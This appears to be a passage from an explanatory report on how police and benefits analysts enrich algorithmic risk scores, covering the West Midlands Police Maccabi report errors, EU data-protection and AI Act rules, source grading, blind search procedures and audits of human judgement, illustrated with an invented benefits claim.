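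The false match appeared in the report of 24 October, but the group had advised the ban on 16 October, so Copilot's error can't explain that advice. The letter connects only this one of the eight errors with AI. Even if the force had banned Copilot, the report would still have described a victim as an attacker and one injured officer as several.

### Around the intelligence unit

West Midlands Police had staff whose job was to assess such material. But some of the information in the report had never gone through the force's intelligence structure, and the intelligence bronze commander took no part in preparing the report. As a result, Cooke writes, the force didn't properly validate everything it relied on. He doesn't say in his letter which items bypassed the intelligence staff, so we can't tell how many of the errors they would have had a chance to catch.

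The force also lacked some of the records a checker would need. Nobody recorded the meeting of 1 October, and the officer who attended disposed of the handwritten notes after turning them into an email. When the Dutch and British accounts later differed, the inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said or how the officer had understood it. An email written soon afterwards is better than a memory, but it contains the writer's interpretation, and a reader cannot tell from it whether a number was misheard.

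The force consulted only the Dutch police and apparently did not speak to forces in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. If those matches had been peaceful, the group should have heard about them, because the one violent night in Amsterdam would then look more like an exception and be weaker evidence about the next match. If those matches had also been violent, they would have supported the force's recommendation better than the claims it used.

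### How the report gained authority

The chair of the advisory group had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and had said the group would use the report to consider the matter afresh. Its members could have looked up the West Ham match themselves, but they had no way to check the rest, such as a remark by a Dutch commander at a meeting they had not attended. They also faced an unusually large and senior group of police officers, who argued firmly for one option. Cooke concludes that this left them with little or no choice but to accept that option.

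The second look on 24 October might have caught earlier mistakes, but its evidence came from the same force, and the commander who wrote the report had recommended the ban. The most senior level of the force approved the report. Such approval can easily look like a check, but it does not verify the information if the officer giving it has not seen the sources.

An officer told inspectors that the force based its main media messages on the report, so its errors became public statements. The public would have had even less information to check them against than the advisory group had. The silver commander also recorded a briefing for the officers on duty at the match. He said the decision had been specifically about the behaviour of the travelling fans, but the group had also considered the likelihood of protests and wider disorder. The officers may have started work with a harsher view of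 Maccabi's supporters than the evidence justified, although the letter doesn't cover whether this affected how they behaved.

On 23 November, *The Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the material. Cooke thought this unsurprising, because only some of the report came from the Dutch. The rest came from other sources the force had gathered during its planning. If the report had shown the source of each sentence, readers would have known which sentences to ask the Dutch about.

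### Who bore the harm

The ban affected supporters who had wanted to watch the match, including people who had never been to Amsterdam. It also affected Jewish people in Birmingham who had no interest in football. Before the decision, a regional representative of the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, told the force that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community and would seem insensitive so soon after the terrorist attack on a Manchester synagogue on 2 October. He also warned the force that he did not speak for local Jews, but the force consulted them only after recommending the ban.

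The report also contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have removed before giving it to the group. Recordings from 16 October show that some members already believed someone had leaked the group's impending decision to the media. Someone then leaked the report too. The force had skipped the checks that could have shown whether each item was true and whether the group should see it.

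It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the errors. Cooke accepts that the match was high-risk and that the disorder in Amsterdam had been significant. The oral briefings on 7 and 16 October were broadly accurate, and the group advised the ban after hearing them, so it might have done the same without the written errors. But it had received the gold commander's letter by then, and Cooke thinks the inaccuracies were in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation. He says the force should have questioned its recommendation more thoroughly, but he doesn't claim that correct information would have changed the decision.

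The errors about the match came to light much sooner than those in the Gangs Matrix. A newspaper obtained the report, phoned the Dutch police and published its doubts 30 days after the 24 October meeting. The Matrix ran for more than five years before the regulator began to investigate. Journalists and politicians had been watching the decision about the match from the start, and the report made claims about public events that others had witnessed. A Matrix entry concerned one young person, who often didn't know about the entry, and the people who received it had no reason to check it with anyone.

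## Which rules and procedures keep added context reliable?

A housing officer who received the Gangs Matrix could not tell whether an entry came from a conviction or from one officer's impression. *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, requires member states to make their police distinguish facts from personal assessments "as far as possible". Before police pass on personal data, they must check its quality "as far as practicable" and, where possible, add the information the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete, reliable and current it is. If they later find that they sent incorrect data, they must tell the recipient without delay.

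### What the law requires of the information

Article 7 of the directive sets out these duties, which apply to the added information itself. If a police analyst had written the note on claim 4471, the van would count as a fact and "Probably undeclared income from removals work" as an assessment. She would have to keep the two apart, and anyone she sent them to should be told that only a name connects the web page to the claimant.

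Article 6 also requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims, and others such as witnesses and associates. The Gangs Matrix and the Birmingham match report both confused these roles. Under Article 14, people can ask what data the police hold on them and get any available information about its origin, but member states may restrict this right, for example to protect an investigation.

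Facts and assessments can be hard to tell apart. An academic paper, *The Law Enforcement Directive*, treats this as one of three conceptual problems that make the directive ambiguous in practice. "He is in a gang" may be an assessment, but "an officer reported on 3 May that he is in a gang" is a fact about a report. An analyst can restate any opinion as a fact in this way by recording who held it. This preserves the item's origin, but the reader still can't tell from it whether the officer was right.

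The directive also covers only personal data. At the station Waardenburg studied, Article 7 had more bearing on the analysts' additions than on the model's output, because CAS scored map squares while the suspects' names that analysts typed beside the scores were personal data. A benefits office that only corrects overpayments isn't investigating crime, so it would normally come under the EU's general data protection law instead.

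A rule can also exclude a type of source. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* mention that the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders to take information from social networks when they assess whether a customer can repay. The ban prevents wrong matches on such sites but also excludes any useful information there.

### Checking matches in passenger data

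The EU Court's main ruling on human checks of automated matches concerns air travel. Airlines send passenger records to national units, which compare them automatically with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, the Commission's impact assessment indicated that five out of six people flagged were false matches. EU law therefore requires a person to review each match individually, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

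In June 2022, the Court ruled in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*, that whether the system is appropriate essentially depends on this review working properly. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and that the Court also wanted reliable documentation and self-monitoring. The European Commission says the reviewer must use objective criteria to decide whether the match concerns someone who may be involved in this specific case.

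An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewers. Suppose the system flags 600 passengers, 100 of them correctly. If reviewers clear 80% of the false matches and mistakenly clear 5% of the correct ones, 195 people remain, of whom 95 are correct matches, so the share of correct matches rises from one in six to about one in two. If the reviewers confirm everything, the share stays at one in six, but every match has a person's approval, which makes it look more reliable to whoever receives it.

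The Court also limited the sources of information. According to IEU Monitoring, the national units may compare passenger data only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have put under alert, and those databases must not be discriminatory. EDRi doubts that any police database can meet this condition. If police add people to a database because of biased stops, a reviewer who correctly confirms that a passenger is listed has still not checked why the police added them.

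### Facts that have to come first

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on assessing personality traits and characteristics. The ban, in Article 5(1)(d), doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

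The word "already" matters for analysts because, when this exception applies, police usually have a reasonable suspicion before they use the system. An analyst who starts with a high score and then looks for facts to justify it reverses this order. The guidelines also accept that further elements can mean a prediction is no longer based solely on profiling, but only if those elements are "real, substantial and meaningful". Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the guidelines are not binding, so the courts may read the law differently.

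Adding more personal details to a profile wouldn't be enough. The AI Act's examples of characteristics include a person's debts, place of residence and type of car, so adding a van only makes the profile longer. The European Commission contrasts this with an investigation of two people whom police suspect of planning an armed robbery, where officers can verify that the suspects took part in dark web chats about buying weapons. The chats also come from the internet, but they concern the suspected crime, and police have established who wrote them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a tool that rates children as riskier because they have a high-risk sibling or friend is likely to be illegal.

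Place-based systems such as CAS generally fall outside the ban. But if a system uses a location's score to profile someone who lives there, the guidelines treat that as a prediction about a person. The guidelines don't discuss an analyst who writes a suspect's name next to the location by hand. The ban applies to AI systems, so it probably wouldn't cover the analyst's note, but the Law Enforcement Directive would.

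The ban also excludes administrative offences, so it would not normally apply to a model used to detect benefit errors, though a separate ban on social scoring might. The guidelines give the example of a welfare agency whose fraud model uses people's behaviour on social platforms, which the guidelines class as unrelated to the benefit. Adding a human assessment doesn't make such a score legal if the score still plays a sufficiently important role in the decision. But if the model uses only relevant data and the analyst reads the claimant's social media herself, her search isn't part of the AI system's score, so other law has to govern it.

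### Where the law only requires a person

Some rules require a person to be involved but set few requirements for what that person should know. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive prohibits decisions that seriously affect someone and are based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. An official who reads the score and a web page about the wrong person has intervened, so this rule alone wouldn't prevent the mistaken identity.

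The EU Court's ruling on SCHUFA (C-634/21), a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans, makes it harder to claim that a person made a decision. The Court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision under EU data protection law if the company making the final decision draws strongly on it. This matters for an office where officials almost always follow the score. The ruling doesn't set a standard for the material an analyst adds.

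Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that fall outside the crime prediction ban because a human assessment is based on facts. The people overseeing these systems need the training, competence and authority to interpret the output correctly, deal with the risk of automation bias, and intervene. The European Commission adds that they should make sure any crime prediction is based on objective and verifiable facts.

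These oversight duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved the start date for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The ban on crime prediction from profiling alone has applied since February 2025. Even when Article 14 takes effect, its warning about automation bias will do little to prevent one-sided searches. An analyst can distrust the model, interpret its score correctly and still open only the records where she expects to find something bad.

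### Grading the source and the content

In British police intelligence reports, officers grade a source separately from what the source says. They first rate the source as reliable, untested or not reliable. A second code records whether the source knows the information directly or indirectly, whether indirect information is corroborated, and whether the officer suspects that the information is false. A third code governs who may receive the information.

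The two grades can differ. A neighbour who has always been truthful may be repeating a rumour, and a person who often lies may have seen a burglary himself. An officer would check the rumour by finding the original witness and the liar's account by looking for other evidence, but a single mark such as "medium confidence" would not show which check is needed.

Grading makes colleagues less likely to change "web page in the same name" to "runs a business" as they pass it on. It takes perhaps a minute per item, plus the time to train people to grade consistently. It works only if anyone who copies the item also copies its grade, and if the item goes through the staff who grade it. Some of the material in the Birmingham report did not go through those staff.

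Grades don't show how far an item should change a risk estimate. The benefits office could learn part of this by checking a sample of the web pages given the lowest grade. If only a third of them belong to the right person, officials could read that grade as a one-in-three chance that a page belongs to the right person. No trial seems to have compared decisions based on graded and ungraded additions to a risk score, so the case for grading rests on the kinds of error it should prevent.

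### Separate fields for scores, facts and guesses

A form with separate fields helps the official see that a stated cause is the analyst's guess and not the model's reason. The first field holds the score, what raised it and the model's inputs. The second holds checked facts, each with its source and the date it was checked. The third holds the analyst's hypothesis and a way to test it. Nothing should move from the hypothesis field to the fact field unless someone records how they confirmed it.

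The list of inputs also helps prevent double counting. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, recommend showing practitioners which variables a tool uses, so that they don't override a score because of something it already includes. Police may have reasons to keep the list from the public, since people could conceal whatever raises their score, but a force can still show it to its own analysts.

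The hypothesis field should be optional, because having to explain a high score makes the suspicion seem more likely. Analysts who fill it in should also write down a plausible alternative explanation.

The main drawback is a longer form, and the Dutch police analysts eventually cut their document to a single slide. No trial seems to have tested such a form with working officials. The best support is indirect. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording that reflects real uncertainty helps readers.

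### Searching before seeing the score

Forensic scientists have developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to limit how much context affects their reading of evidence. An examiner studies and documents the fingerprint from the crime scene before she sees the suspect's print. She then records any changes she makes to her notes. If the suspect's print leads her to "find" a detail in a blurred area, the record shows that she added it later.

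An analyst could do the same by working through a fixed list of sources before seeing the score. She would record what she found in each source, even if she found nothing, and then open the score and its computed reasons. She could then search again, because the reasons may suggest where to look. If two moves raised the score, for example, the rent and the household are obvious things to check. The file would show which items she found before seeing the score and which she found afterwards.

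Hiding the score completely is hard, because analysts who receive only flagged claims know that every claim has a high score. The office could mix 100 randomly chosen unflagged claims with the 400 flagged ones. Analysts would still have reason to suspect each claim, since about 24% of the claims in the mixed queue would contain an overpayment, compared with 30% of the flagged claims. But they wouldn't know which claims the model had flagged, so their search couldn't depend on whether a claim was flagged.

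The procedure takes longer, because the analyst checks every source on the list even when the score would have pointed her straight to the right one. Forming a view first may also make people dismiss the score, as the Douglas County caseworkers often did when it contradicted them. Their example doesn't show that the order caused this, because no group saw the score first. Still, the risk is a reason to have analysts record only their findings at this stage and make their judgment later.

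The forensic experiments don't show that this procedure makes enriched risk scores more accurate, and nobody seems to have tested that.

### Searching claims that nobody flagged

The office's analysts found something suspicious in about 65% of the flagged claims, but the office had no comparable figure for unflagged ones. The 100 unflagged claims also provide that figure, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points in either direction. That is precise enough to show whether analysts find something suspicious nearly as often in unflagged claims.

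An item may be far more common in flagged claims and still add no information beyond the score, as with the mail redirections. The office therefore also has to compare the outcomes of claims that have the same score, with and without the item.

Ten lookups on each of 100 unflagged claims would add 1,000 lookups to the 4,000 for the flagged ones, increasing the work by a quarter. They would also intrude on the privacy of people nobody suspects. Data protection law requires personal data to be relevant and "not excessive", so the office would need a good justification and should delete the results once it has counted them. It could instead search older claims that were randomly selected for review, whose outcomes it already knows, although web pages and registers may have changed since the review.

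Apparently no one has tested control searches in this setting either, but they need testing less than the other procedures do, because their benefit doesn't depend on changing how analysts think. An office that knows how often it finds the same thing among ordinary claimants can correct its figures, even if its analysts are as biased as before.

### Logging additions and following the outcomes

The office can learn whether an item predicts anything only if it records the item the same way every time and later adds the outcome. Kent and colleagues recommend a similar practice for overrides. They say practitioners should depart from a tool's output only because of individual circumstances it doesn't capture, and should document the reason. They also recommend that an oversight committee track how often practitioners override the tool and in which direction.

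A working group of academics and police staff, who discussed four existing tools, recommends that committees pay particular attention to downward overrides. The group cites a study by Guay and Parent (2018) in which overrides appeared to make a tool's predictions less accurate, with upward changes doing better than downward ones. The group's recommendations are expert advice, not the result of a trial.

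An audit can take years to give useful answers. Suppose 50 flagged claimants a year have bought a van, and 30% of all claims with the same score contain an overpayment. If the true rate among van buyers is 40%, the office needs about 170 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take more than three years. The office may never have enough cases to test a rare fact.

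The outcomes also have to be independent of the added information. If an official records an overpayment because he believed the removals page, the page will seem to have predicted it. Whoever establishes the outcome should therefore work from payment and income records. The office also needs outcomes for claims that officials cleared because of added information. If officials cleared 100 such claims and a random review of 20 found six overpayments, that would suggest about 30 among the 100, though the true number could easily be anywhere from about 15 to 50.

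Checking a tool's accuracy is harder for police than for the benefits office, because the police response to a high score can change the outcome, while a benefits review uncovers an overpayment that already exists. Suppose 200 people each have a 40% chance of reoffending, and home visits reduce it to 20%. About 40 of them would reoffend instead of 80, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the tool had overstated their risk by a factor of two. Kent and colleagues point out that some randomised trials could separate the tool's accuracy from the effect of the police response, but would need substantial resources and national approval. They also think it would be wrong to switch off a tool and let preventable harm occur just to measure its accuracy.

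Oversight can take more resources than an organisation is willing to commit. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, stopped using its own risk tool in 2021, apparently because it took too many resources to keep refining the model in line with ethical and legal oversight. But outside checks can find problems that staff miss. Kent and colleagues report that an independent evaluation of the system that police in England and Wales use for registered sex offenders found inconsistent assessments that internal monitoring had missed.

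### Testing whether people add information

An organisation can also use a log of decisions and outcomes to test its people's judgement as a whole. *Auditing for Human Expertise* describes a test that takes only a few steps. Using data on 3,617 patients at three hospitals, the paper found that emergency physicians knew things that a risk score for bleeding patients didn't capture. The score used nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure.

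The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. They then randomly swapped the physicians' decisions within some of the pairs and counted the errors again, repeating this 1,000 times. Swapping should increase the number of errors if the physicians know something beyond the nine characteristics, and should make no difference on average if they don't.

A pair is informative only if one patient needed hospital care and the other did not, and the physicians admitted one and sent the other home. Of 1,000 pairs, 44 met these conditions, and in 42 of them the physicians admitted the right patient. If they had been guessing, they would have been right in about 22. The score could not distinguish between the patients in each pair, so the physicians must have used something else, perhaps what a patient told them about taking blood thinners.

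This doesn't mean that the physicians were more accurate than the score.

| Rule for admitting patients | Patients admitted | Decisions that were correct | Patients needing care who were admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

A threshold of 1 gave more correct decisions than the physicians did and missed only slightly more patients who needed care. A hospital that looked only at this comparison might have replaced the physicians and lost the information they had. The rule in the last row would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care, which shows why the share of correct decisions is a poor target by itself.

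The test can show that people know something extra, but not how valuable that knowledge is or where it came from. It also works poorly when a model uses many inputs. The Douglas County model uses 460 items, so hardly any two families would be identical. An office can pair cases by score instead, which tests whether people add anything to that particular score. The method also doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, as a police visit might. The hospital data had less of this problem, because a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment, and the researchers counted patients who went home and came back within 30 days.

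Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn the test into a method for adding human judgement to predictions. They sort cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can usefully predict the outcome. Within each group, they fit a simple equation that predicts the outcome from the person's judgement. In groups where the judgement contains no information about the outcome, the equation gives it no weight.

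They prove that this reduces the mean squared error, compared with the best model of that type, by at least

4 × (covariance of judgement and outcome)²

within each group, apart from a small term for how well the grouping worked. The covariance measures how strongly the judgement and the outcome vary together. Suppose the 400 claims with a score of 30% form one such group, and an analyst marks half of them as suspicious. If 50% of the claims she marks contain an overpayment and 10% of the others do, the covariance is 0.10. The guaranteed reduction is 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.17.

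When Alur and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays, the algorithms were often more accurate than the physicians on average, but human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method can identify those patients in advance. This may be its most useful feature for an office with limited staff, because analysts could concentrate on the groups of cases where their additions have helped before. But the researchers used past judgements and known outcomes, so they didn't test whether analysts would do as well if they knew they were getting only the difficult cases.

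### One claim from search to outcome

Here is how claim 4471 would go through these steps. It arrives without a score in a queue of 500 claims, and the analyst can't see whether the model flagged it. She checks the ten sources on her list. The vehicle register shows the van, tenancy records show two moves, and the landlord's statement shows a rent that matches the claim. A web search finds the removals page. The other six sources show nothing.

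She grades the page as untested, with only a name linking it to the claimant. She then phones the firm, and a different man answers and confirms that he owns it. She records this in the log so that any colleague who finds the page later won't add it. She leaves the page out of the official's file because people can keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false.

Then she opens the score, sees that the two moves raised it and completes the form.

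| Field | Entry for claim 4471 |
| --- | --- |
| Score | 30%; it would be 5% without the two address changes |
| Model's inputs | Time since last review, earlier corrections, address changes |
| Checked facts | Two moves (already in the score); rent matches the claim; van bought two months ago |
| Known effect on risk | Van: none in past claims. Rent: not yet known |
| Hypothesis | Someone may have joined the household during a move. Alternative: the claimant reported everything correctly |
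| Test | Ask who lived at each address |
| Sources that showed nothing | Six, listed in the log |

The official asks about the household and checks the payments. He finds that nobody had moved in and that the claim is sound, as are 70% of claims with this score. He records the outcome, and the analyst's entries become one case in the audit.

Suppose the office finds after a year that web searches turned up a business under the claimant's name for 90 of the 400 flagged claims and 23 of the 100 unflagged ones. Of those 90 flagged claims, 27 contained an overpayment. This is the same 30% that the score already gave, so the office can stop these searches.

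The rent statements were more useful. The rent on the statement differed from the rent claimed in 80 flagged cases, and 60 of these contained an overpayment. The two matched in 320 flagged cases, including claim 4471, and 60 of these contained an overpayment. That is a risk of about 19%, just below the office's 20% threshold for a review. Next year the office could add the comparison to the model and not review claims where the rent matches. This would spare 260 people a needless review but miss 60 overpayments.
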